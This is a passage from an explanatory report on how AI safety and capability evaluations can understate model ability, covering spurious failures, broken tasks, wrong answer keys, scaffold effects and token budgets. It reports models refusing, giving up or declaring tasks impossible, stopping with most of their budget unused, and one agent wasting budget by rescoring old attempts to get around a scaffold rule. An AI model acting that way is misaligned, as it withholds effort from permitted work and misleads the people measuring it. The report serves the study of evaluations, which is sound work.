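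Other faults were less obvious. Three models started some tasks and then gave up, declaring them impossible, asking for help or writing instructions for a human to follow. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a tool call in every message. Two reasoning models barely used their reasoning mode, even though the institute had set it to "high". For another model, 31% of transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. Most of these would be spurious failures under METR's definition, whose examples include refusals and giving up with tokens to spare.

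The institute didn't fix the faults and rerun the tasks, so its review doesn't show how much higher the scores would have been, though the institute thought B4's might have been much higher. Its automated message labelling also covered only a small part of the material. Checking ten failed transcripts from each model cost about £300. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would have cost roughly £21,000, or somewhat less because successful runs were shorter.

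### Faults outside the model

A transcript can show that a command failed without showing that it would have succeeded on a different machine. Anthropic began studying infrastructure noise because its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match those on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard's system allowed short spikes in memory use, while Anthropic's stopped the run when they occurred.

Tripling the limits removed about two-thirds of the infrastructure errors, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain. Some of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, like the 14 runs in the worked example that failed again after the repair. Counting every crashed run as a success would have overstated the model's ability.

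The gains came only with even larger limits, which allowed methods that need more resources. One task asks for a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models install large data-science packages and run out of memory before they attempt a solution, although the task can also be solved with code that does the mathematics from scratch and needs less memory. Whether the crash is a spurious failure depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker can rent a bigger machine, so a test of misuse should normally provide one. If the test is of a product that has to run on small machines, the crash is a real weakness.

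Anthropic recommends setting two memory levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher amount at which the system stops the task. Testers should choose the gap so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench has since used this approach to set the resources for its version 4.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the output limit. Memory affects scores more on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory raised scores by only 1.54 percentage points.

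The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that earlier joint exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". In the cybersecurity part of this third exercise, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on two sets of hacking tasks and varied the settings. A higher temperature (more random word choice) lowered one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. Removing single tools or changing single prompts made no significant difference, but with only two models and limited statistical power, this is weak evidence that tools and prompts don't matter. The temperature results support the participants' advice to try out settings such as temperature separately for each model before the full test.

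The same exercise found faults in the virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The tasks could still be solved by other routes, which the participants thought more capable models would probably have found. They could conclude only that the faults might have lowered the scores. When a stronger model could have worked around a fault, the failure is hard to classify because it reflects both the broken machine and the tested model's limited resourcefulness.

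A model sometimes fails a task because nobody could solve it as written. After Terminal-Bench's repairs for version 2.1, each task was solved by at least one agent, so some tasks that had looked too hard for current models had been broken. Anthropic advises that when the strongest models score 0% over many attempts, the task is usually broken. This rule needs care in safety testing, which often includes tasks that testers expect to be beyond current models. A reference solution, a known answer that passes the grader, can show that a task is solvable.

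Testers may also drop tasks they can't get to run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the missing 23. That difference hardly matters for most purposes, but it could matter if the score is close to a threshold.

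### When the answer key is wrong

Grading errors like those Anthropic found in CORE-Bench also occur when experts write the answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A specialist could typically solve one in about a day or less. To avoid relying on a language model as the grader, they rewrote the questions to have numerical answers that a program could check.

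The team at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, then went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in their solutions. After the physicists corrected them, all of those answers turned out to be right, and Astra's final score was 49 of 50. A separate check found that two questions did not fully specify their conventions, so the team accepted more than one answer to them. One of the few failures by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was also uninformative about its ability. With web access, it repeatedly hit its output limit on one problem and gave no valid answer, but it solved the same problem without web access.

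Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose three of the 50 official answers are wrong. A model that can't solve 25 of the problems will appear to fail a few more, but most of its apparent failures will still be real. If a model can solve all but one, the wrong answers would account for most of its apparent failures. In a dangerous-capability test, accurate scores matter most for the most able models.

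Graders also pass runs that should have failed, and testers who read only the failures will miss these mistakes. In another part of the joint exercise, two language models judged whether agents behaved safely when faced with fraud and sensitive information. They disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages.

### What changes when failure is good news

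Most of the remedies so far are ordinary habits of machine-learning work, and they carry over to safety testing almost unchanged. Engineers read raw outputs before they trust an average, run a known correct answer through the grader, try an older model whose score they can predict, change one thing at a time, and repeat runs to see how much the result varies by chance. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re automated part of this work for Terminal-Bench, using software checks and a language model that reviewed the tasks.

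How serious a fault is depends on whether the tester is ranking models or comparing one model with a fixed threshold. Buchanan and colleagues found that the repairs to Terminal-Bench raised scores but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The broken tasks would therefore have mattered little to a company that only wanted the best agent. They would be a serious problem for a safety tester using a fixed threshold, because a fault that lowers every model's score by the same amount can still put a dangerous model below the threshold. METR's time horizons followed the same pattern. Dropping the seven faulty tasks raised the figures for both the older GPT-5 and the new model by about 28%, so the comparison between them held even though both figures changed.

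Engineers building a product investigate a low score because they want a higher one. A company has no such reason to investigate a low score on a dangerous-capability test, so testers need a rule that requires them to do so. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that researchers take an adversarial attitude to their own results and publish their checks along with the scores. METR goes further by requiring a written explanation of every failed run, so that testers cannot treat an unexamined failure as a sign of inability.

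Some failures will stay unexplained even after careful reading. Safety testers do better to report these as unknown, though a product team can reasonably count them as failures, since a customer would experience them that way. In the worked example, suppose the testers can attribute 46 of the 56 remaining failures to real limits but can't explain the other ten. They could report that the model solves between 44% and 54% of the tasks. If the threshold were 50%, they could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

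## How much do prompts and scaffolds change the score?

After testers have fixed the obvious faults, they can still choose among many working prompts and scaffolds. In published comparisons that keep the model fixed, the effect of this choice ranges from nothing measurable to a score many times higher. Because the effect varies so much, testers can't account for it by adding a standard allowance to the measured score. They need to know when the effect is likely to be large.

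### Gains expressed as training compute

Early results were hard to compare because each came from a different benchmark, and a ten-point gain on a maths test may mean something quite different from a ten-point gain on a quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match the improvement from a technique without using it.

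To calculate the gain from a technique, researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute *C* when it uses the technique. They then estimate *C′*, the compute needed to train a model to reach the same score without the technique. The gain is *C′* / *C*. For example, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model scored higher on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the gain was at least 540 / 62, or about 9.

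Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. With an agent scaffold called LATS, GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 on a programming test. GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 10, although LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per problem. The gain from a technique could vary widely between benchmarks. Fine-tuning a model to use tools produced a gain of over 20 on factual and mathematical questions but did not significantly improve translation, even though one of the tools was a translator.

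Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. When they repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with newer models, the gains were smaller. The measure also works badly for agents. A language model without tools can't carry out a chemical synthesis however much compute went into training it, so *C′* has no meaningful value. For many scaffolds, they gave no figure.

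### METR's 2024 experiment

METR compared post-training, the work a developer does on a model after the main training run, with what an outside team could add. It used 195 tasks that it had kept out of its agent development, ranging from coding and server repair to web research. In METR's simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. That increase was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffold.

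METR then tried to improve on the June version. It rewrote prompts, added tools for browsing and file editing, and finally had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The score rose 8 points to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant, and both scores had a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold could lower the score even though METR's improvements raised it little.

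METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work. It said its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It had included some task families only after seeing a similar agent succeed on them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents, and it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. But few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones. OpenAI had probably put less effort into training GPT-4 for those, so others might still find easy improvements.

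### Two hacking benchmarks

Two results from the same year suggested that such improvements existed in cybersecurity. Meta published the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark and concluded from the low scores that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, then tested models on it with their own scaffold, Project Naptime. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another.

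Those figures combine the effects of the scaffold and extra attempts. GPT-4 Turbo's results on the first group separate the two. With the original prompt, it scored 0.02 in one attempt and 0.20 in twenty. In Naptime, it scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten, so most of the gain came from the new setup. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited, scoring 0.19 in twenty attempts with the original prompt and 0.21 in Naptime. The team found that some tests in the second group had an unintended easy solution. With that removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in Naptime and 0.32 with the original prompt, both in twenty attempts.

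*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar jump on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks. Its agent solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%). The team left out another 15, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. Earlier teams had reported 29%, 40% and 72%, but with different models and different selections of tasks. The agent that scored 72% was tested on 100 tasks. If all 72 it solved were among the 85 that the later team kept, it would have scored 85% on those 85 tasks.

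The team's own baseline is a better comparison. GPT-4o solved 50% of the 85 tasks in ten attempts with the benchmark's default agent and 92% in five attempts with the redesigned one. When the team undid its changes one at a time, the score stayed between 85% and 92%, so no single change accounted for the improvement. Turtayev and colleagues suspected the models had seen some of the answers in training, but believed the gains from better agent design were real.

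### CORE-Bench, step by step

Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks about reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95% after several changes, whose effects Anthropic's account did not separate. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's maintainers in December 2025, separates the main ones. The maintainers also run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests many models in standard scaffolds. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, with the original grading. Corrected grading raised the score from 78% to 95%.

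The maintainers found grading problems in nine tasks. They had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range calculated from the three results. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, so the scorer rejected correct answers over rounding. The maintainers regraded eight tasks by hand, including some with ambiguous instructions, and dropped the ninth because it depended on a dataset that was no longer online. These errors were hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, but became apparent once Opus 4.5 was solving tasks by correct methods that the maintainers hadn't expected.

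The maintainers gave no regraded score for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, and some of its failures there may also have been grading errors. The 36-point increase from 42% to 78% is therefore only a rough measure of the scaffold's effect.

Claude Code helped some other models less. Sonnet 4 rose from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%, while Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. Nearly all scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard come from a single run, and they move in steps of 2.2 points, which implies 45 tasks. Opus 4.5's gain was therefore 16 tasks, far more than chance would explain. Opus 4.1's loss was four tasks, so it may be noise. Claude Code was also cheaper for Opus 4.5, at $87 for the whole benchmark against $169 with the other scaffold.

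### METR's test of commercial scaffolds

METR measures most of its time horizons in two general-purpose scaffolds, so they might be far too low if Claude Code could nearly double a score. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the best one. In February 2026, METR ran two models in commercial coding agents, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared the results with its existing measurements of the same models in these scaffolds.

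Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR tested this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of tasks from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the time horizon for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's scaffold, may have been slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

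The products could have been at a disadvantage in METR's setup. METR first gave each model the same token budget in either scaffold, then quadrupled the budget for Claude Code, which barely changed the time horizon. It also checked transcripts of tasks on which the products did much worse, and corrected cases where the scorer had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It acknowledged that its adapted versions of the products were still rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained especially for Codex might have done better in that scaffold. The author doubted that this would have more than doubled the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a large error in a safety test, so the result does not rule out differences that matter.

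### Surveys of many models and scaffolds

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data on 18 models. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another at about a hundredth of the cost. The scaffold also affected how models ranked on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web research and reading files. Two models had only about a 58% chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% if the reordering were random. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the order mostly stayed the same.

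Gundlach and colleagues claim that scaffolds accounted for more of the variation in performance than models did, but they adjusted for price before making that comparison. Stronger models usually cost more, so the adjustment probably removed part of the difference between models. Most scaffolds in the data also ran on only one benchmark, and the team used a single general-purpose scaffold as the baseline for most of its comparisons. They noted that a weaker baseline would have made the alternatives look better.

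In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison, with three scaffolds, five models and predictions published in advance. The largest difference was for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the harder of two question sets, where it scored 56% in a plain ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing.

That 28-point gap leaves out the many runs in the more structured scaffolds that were stopped by a fault in Anthropic's service. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The ReAct agent also had different tools, with a web browser in place of the search tool and no text editor. The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools and helped Opus about equally, so it's unclear whether the tools or the structure made the difference. Starace had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, and a model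 that can't reason at length by itself may gain more from a scaffold that makes it plan.

### Prompts that change how hard a model tries

Most of these studies changed the agent's tools or structure. An experiment in June 2026 instead tested whether an agent fully used the resources it already had. Opus 4.6 had to discover a hidden judge's taste by trying out instructions for a poem-writing model and asking the judge to score the poems. It could request only a limited number of scores, and when the limit was high, it often stopped with most of them unused.

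Two simple changes together roughly doubled the agent's results. First, a prompt told the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect results were possible, and gave some general advice on testing ideas. Second, whenever the agent tried to finish, the scaffold shut it down and started a fresh copy in the same workspace, with a summary of the work so far. On GPT-5.5, just telling the agent that the task was learnable raised its score from 0.13 to 0.41.

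Scaffolds that only demanded more effort failed. One version answered every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually replied that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its budget left on average. Another version withheld the final scoring until the agent had used 95% of its budget, and the agent used up its remaining budget by rescoring old attempts in large batches.

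The successful prompt may count as a hint, because it contains a true statement about the task. But an attacker could make the same statement about any task without knowing whether it was true, so a test of misuse can reasonably include it. The experiment shows that a capable model can stop far too early on an open-ended task. However, the judge's taste in poems has little to do with any dangerous activity, and the experiment gives little idea of how often models stop too early in safety tests.

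### Does the model have to suit the scaffold?

The CORE-Bench maintainers offered two explanations for their result. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent, written for weaker models, might now hold stronger ones back. Under either explanation, the effect of a scaffold depends on which model it runs, which statisticians call an interaction.

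*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of an interaction. It tested five models in four scaffolds that work with any model, and also tested Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in their makers' own products. The table gives the percentage of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that each combination solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Developer's own product |
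|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 49 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 | 56 (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 | not tested |

Opus leads GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30 in PI. The four scores average 49.2%. Across the two scaffolds, Opus averages 5.6 points below that figure and GPT 5.6 points above it. Across the two models, scores average 4.0 points above it in OpenHands and 4.0 points below it in PI. Adding the model and scaffold effects predicts 47.6% for Opus in OpenHands, but it scored 57.1%. The remaining 9.5 points are the interaction, so in this small example the match between model and scaffold matters more than either one alone.

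*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) did the same kind of calculation on a larger scale, with five open-weight models, five scaffolds and 107 medical tasks. Scaffolds and their interaction with the models accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. That is much less than the analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard might suggest, but such shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers include. For example, adding one very weak model would raise the models' share without changing how much any scaffold helps.

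Tuning by the developer does not explain the interaction well. If it were the main cause, a company's own scaffold should reliably get the highest score from its model. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra. Several of these margins amount to only a few tasks, so the results are better evidence against a large advantage for developers' own scaffolds than evidence that any particular rival is better.

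The transcripts suggest a more ordinary cause. When something went wrong, the outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold reported the error in a form the model could use. Li and colleagues examined 192 such occasions, and in 180 of them the model began to respond without a prompt from the scaffold. OpenHands, which stops a run after repeated identical failures, stopped 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi had kept sending an edit command with a required part missing. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits, which helps explain why it did well with PI.

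Many of these would be spurious failures under METR's definition, so some of the scaffold effect these studies report comes from faults that testers should already be fixing. Wang and colleagues found something similar in medicine, where scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how well it did on the questions it answered under every scaffold.

### Does it depend on the task?

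METR suggested that Claude Code and Codex had no advantage in its tests because people normally use them interactively, but its tasks have no user. The transcripts fit this explanation. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed its list of steps to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of going back.

Other comparisons on programming tasks have also found small differences. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. However, they gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, which removed one way scaffolds normally differ. With so few tasks, they also could not rule out that most of the differences were due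 to chance.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 long tasks in AI research and development, a type of work that safety testers watch closely. Each model ran three times per task in Claude Code, in OpenCode (an open-source scaffold) and in its own product. Changing the scaffold moved the average of the three runs by up to 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1, but moved the best of the three by no more than 0.035. In these tests, the scaffold mostly affected how consistently a model did well. Consistency matters less in a test of misuse, where an attacker can keep the best of several attempts.

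The same researchers had an AI system improve a scaffold by studying its runs on three of the tasks. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, with no clear gain on unrelated types. A large improvement on the tasks testers practised on can therefore greatly overstate what they have learned about a model in general.

Task type can't fully explain how much a scaffold changes the score. The 27-point gap between Opus 5's scores in OpenHands and PI came from command-line tasks much like those on which Vats and Golev found almost no difference. The two studies used different models and mostly different scaffolds, and a scaffold that leaves commands hanging can lower scores on any kind of task.

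The gain from a new scaffold also depends heavily on the scaffold it replaces. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code almost doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. In METR's tests, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no gain over ReAct, which METR had already found to suit this model. The CORE-Bench gain may be due as much to CORE-Agent's poor fit with Opus 4.5 as to Claude Code's quality.

### Has post-training already done the work?

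METR's 2024 experiment suggests a third explanation. If developers now train their models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, a scaffold that supplies these abilities adds less. Results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, fit this fairly well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% in three scaffolds of very different complexity. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in one of those scaffolds raised the score by 24 points.

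Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Excluding runs affected by the service fault, this held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. In Project Naptime, the stronger models gained more from the scaffold because the weaker ones couldn't reliably use the tools.

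Post-training plausibly closes most of the gap on the kinds of task developers train for, but a wide gap may remain on harder or more unusual tasks. Developers have good commercial reasons to train models on software engineering, where they can also check the results automatically. They have much less reason to train for tasks that resemble serious misuse. Small scaffold effects on coding benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the effects will be small in dangerous-capability tests, although the two kinds of test overlap considerably in cybersecurity.

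### Do testers lag behind commercial scaffolds?

Critics of current testing argue that companies wouldn't put so much work into products such as Claude Code and Cursor if scaffolds made little difference, and that a small testing team can't match that effort. Some results support them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that developers' reported scores for their own models are consistently higher than the best open-source results, typically by 2 to 4 points. The CORE-Bench maintainers specialize in testing agents, but they learned that their scaffold was lowering Opus 4.5's score only when an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, told them.

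Those who think the lag is small reply that a product can be very valuable without raising the limit of what a model can do, because customers also pay for speed, convenience and the ability to step in when something goes wrong. METR has compared its own scaffolds with the products several times since April 2025 and has not seen a major improvement from the products. On SWE-bench, a minimal scaffold scores within a point of a much more elaborate one. Waiting a few months for a better-trained model has often improved results more than any amount of work on the old model's scaffold.

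For long programming tasks without a user, the evidence favours the second group, since METR's comparison is the most direct test. But the sceptics have a stronger case on specialised tasks. Glazunov and Brand, who were professional security researchers, built a scaffold for their own kind of work and got far more out of the same models than a published benchmark had. A testing team that keeps up with Claude Code on programming might not match such people at hacking. Even when the average difference is only a few points, the difference for a particular model can be much larger, as it was for Opus 5 in PI.

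Testing a model in more than one scaffold is a precaution that takes little extra work. Starace suggests that even one alternative can reveal whether a score is fragile, and Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result to find a system's maximum ability. Taking the best result introduces a small upward bias. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest will be about 4 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the best scaffold on the development set and then running only that one on the test set.

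## How much computing should a tested model be allowed?

A scaffold keeps a model working until the model succeeds, gives up or reaches the limit the testers set. When researchers raise that limit, some scores stay about the same, while others rise enough to change what a tester would conclude about the model.

### The capability curve

Testers can plot the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used, instead of reporting one score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this a capability curve in *More compute, more capability* (2026). Testers need only one batch of long runs to draw it, because they can record how many tokens the model had used in each run when it first got the right answer. Suppose ten runs of up to 50 million tokens include four successes, after 1, 3, 8 and 40 million tokens. The curve is at 10% at 1 million tokens, 30% at 10 million and 40% at 50 million.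 Testers who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported 30%.

If the success rate is still rising at the token limit, the score is only a lower bound, since a larger budget would probably have added more successes. If the success rate has levelled off, more tokens alone are unlikely to help much, although a better scaffold still might.

Testers can estimate a model's score on a small budget by taking its score at that point in a longer run, but this assumes that the model would have worked the same way if the budget had been smaller. METR points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that agents should ideally be told their budget too. Nobody yet knows how much difference this makes in practice.

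*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, 2026) reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to scores on AISI's hacking tasks. Measuring high scores therefore takes a lot of computing. If each doubling adds 3 points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 13 points, and adding another 13 would require raising it to a billion.

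Part of the reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. A task that would take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that growing token use partly reflects the larger tasks that models now complete.

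### Many short attempts

Testers can use the same number of tokens on one long attempt or on several shorter ones that each start from scratch. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts. With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 20, this is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

The formula overestimates the success rate when attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose the 10% is an average over many tasks, and the model solves half of them 20% of the time but can never solve the other half because it lacks knowledge they require. Twenty tries then solve about 49% of the tasks. If the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, repetition adds nothing. Testers should therefore estimate *p* separately for each task before they use the formula. In a real attack, a failed break-in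 may also alert the defenders, which can affect the next attempt.

The formula also counts successes that nobody would notice. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, so they can run twenty attempts and use the one that succeeds. Someone with twenty candidate recipes for a poison would have to test them, which takes time and materials and could expose that person. Research that METR quotes found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of answers models produced increased by four orders of magnitude. But where no automatic check existed, common methods of picking an answer stopped improving after several hundred answers.

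### An experiment with seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is AISI's largest published study of these choices. The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks and added existing results from two sets of hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have results on all seven.

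They used one simple ReAct-style scaffold and three general methods of letting a model do more work:

- They raised the token budget to between 5 and 30 million per run in the main experiment. The hacking runs had up to 50 or 100 million.
- When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part so that it could continue.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. A second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

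Each model attempted each task in the main experiment ten times. In five runs, it received feedback after every submission on whether the answer was correct. In the other five, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. All the hacking runs included feedback on success.

The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the larger one. Where published budgets vary, it uses the top of the range. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

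| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
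| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving when the runs stopped. The gain was only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by just 37%. On HealthBench, every model had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models were still improving slightly and others were not.

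The size of a reported gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows small gains on the same benchmarks because it starts from much higher budgets.

The gain on FrontierMath is the least certain of the large gains. The benchmark has only 12 tasks here, so 11.7 points amounts to between one and two tasks, and newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training. The two oldest models levelled off early on this benchmark, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

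A curve can also flatten because of the stopping rules. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating its answer. Most of these runs had tokens left, so a larger token budget would have made little difference. A different prompt might have helped, as in the poetry experiment, where a model did much better once it knew the task was learnable.

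### What feedback and fresh starts added

Allowing further submissions within a run raised the success rate on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 percentage points. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

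The scoring was generous even for runs without feedback, because a run counted as a success if any of its submitted answers was correct. A real user would have to know which answer to trust. When the team counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers.

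The team also compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. Ten runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was 3 to 6 points and appeared only near the largest budgets. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

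Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026). The number of tokens a model needs to solve a particular task varies fairly little from run to run. If a task usually takes about 8 million tokens, one run of 10 million will probably be long enough, while ten runs of 1 million will probably all stop too soon.

Other work suggests combining the two approaches. On competitive programming problems, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that repeatedly revising one solution gave about 49% accuracy at 160,000 tokens, compared with 45% for separate attempts. Separate attempts finished sooner because they could run in parallel, and combining the two methods gave the highest scores. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), long agent runs at first gained more from extra tokens than repeated sampling would have,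 but at the largest budgets they gained less than repeated sampling would have. Testers can use the point where this switches to decide when to start a new run.

Grading errors also accumulate over many attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and its errors are independent, there is almost a 10% chance that it will accept at least one of ten bad answers. McFadyen and colleagues checked their grader for Humanity's Last Exam and found one false success among 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain the gain on that benchmark.

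The 28-point gain on HealthBench is less certain, because some of it is probably grading noise. The grader made large errors, which the team argued cancel out because they go about equally in both directions. That is true of an average, but a best-of-ten score favours answers that the grader happened to overrate.

### Hacking tasks and time horizons

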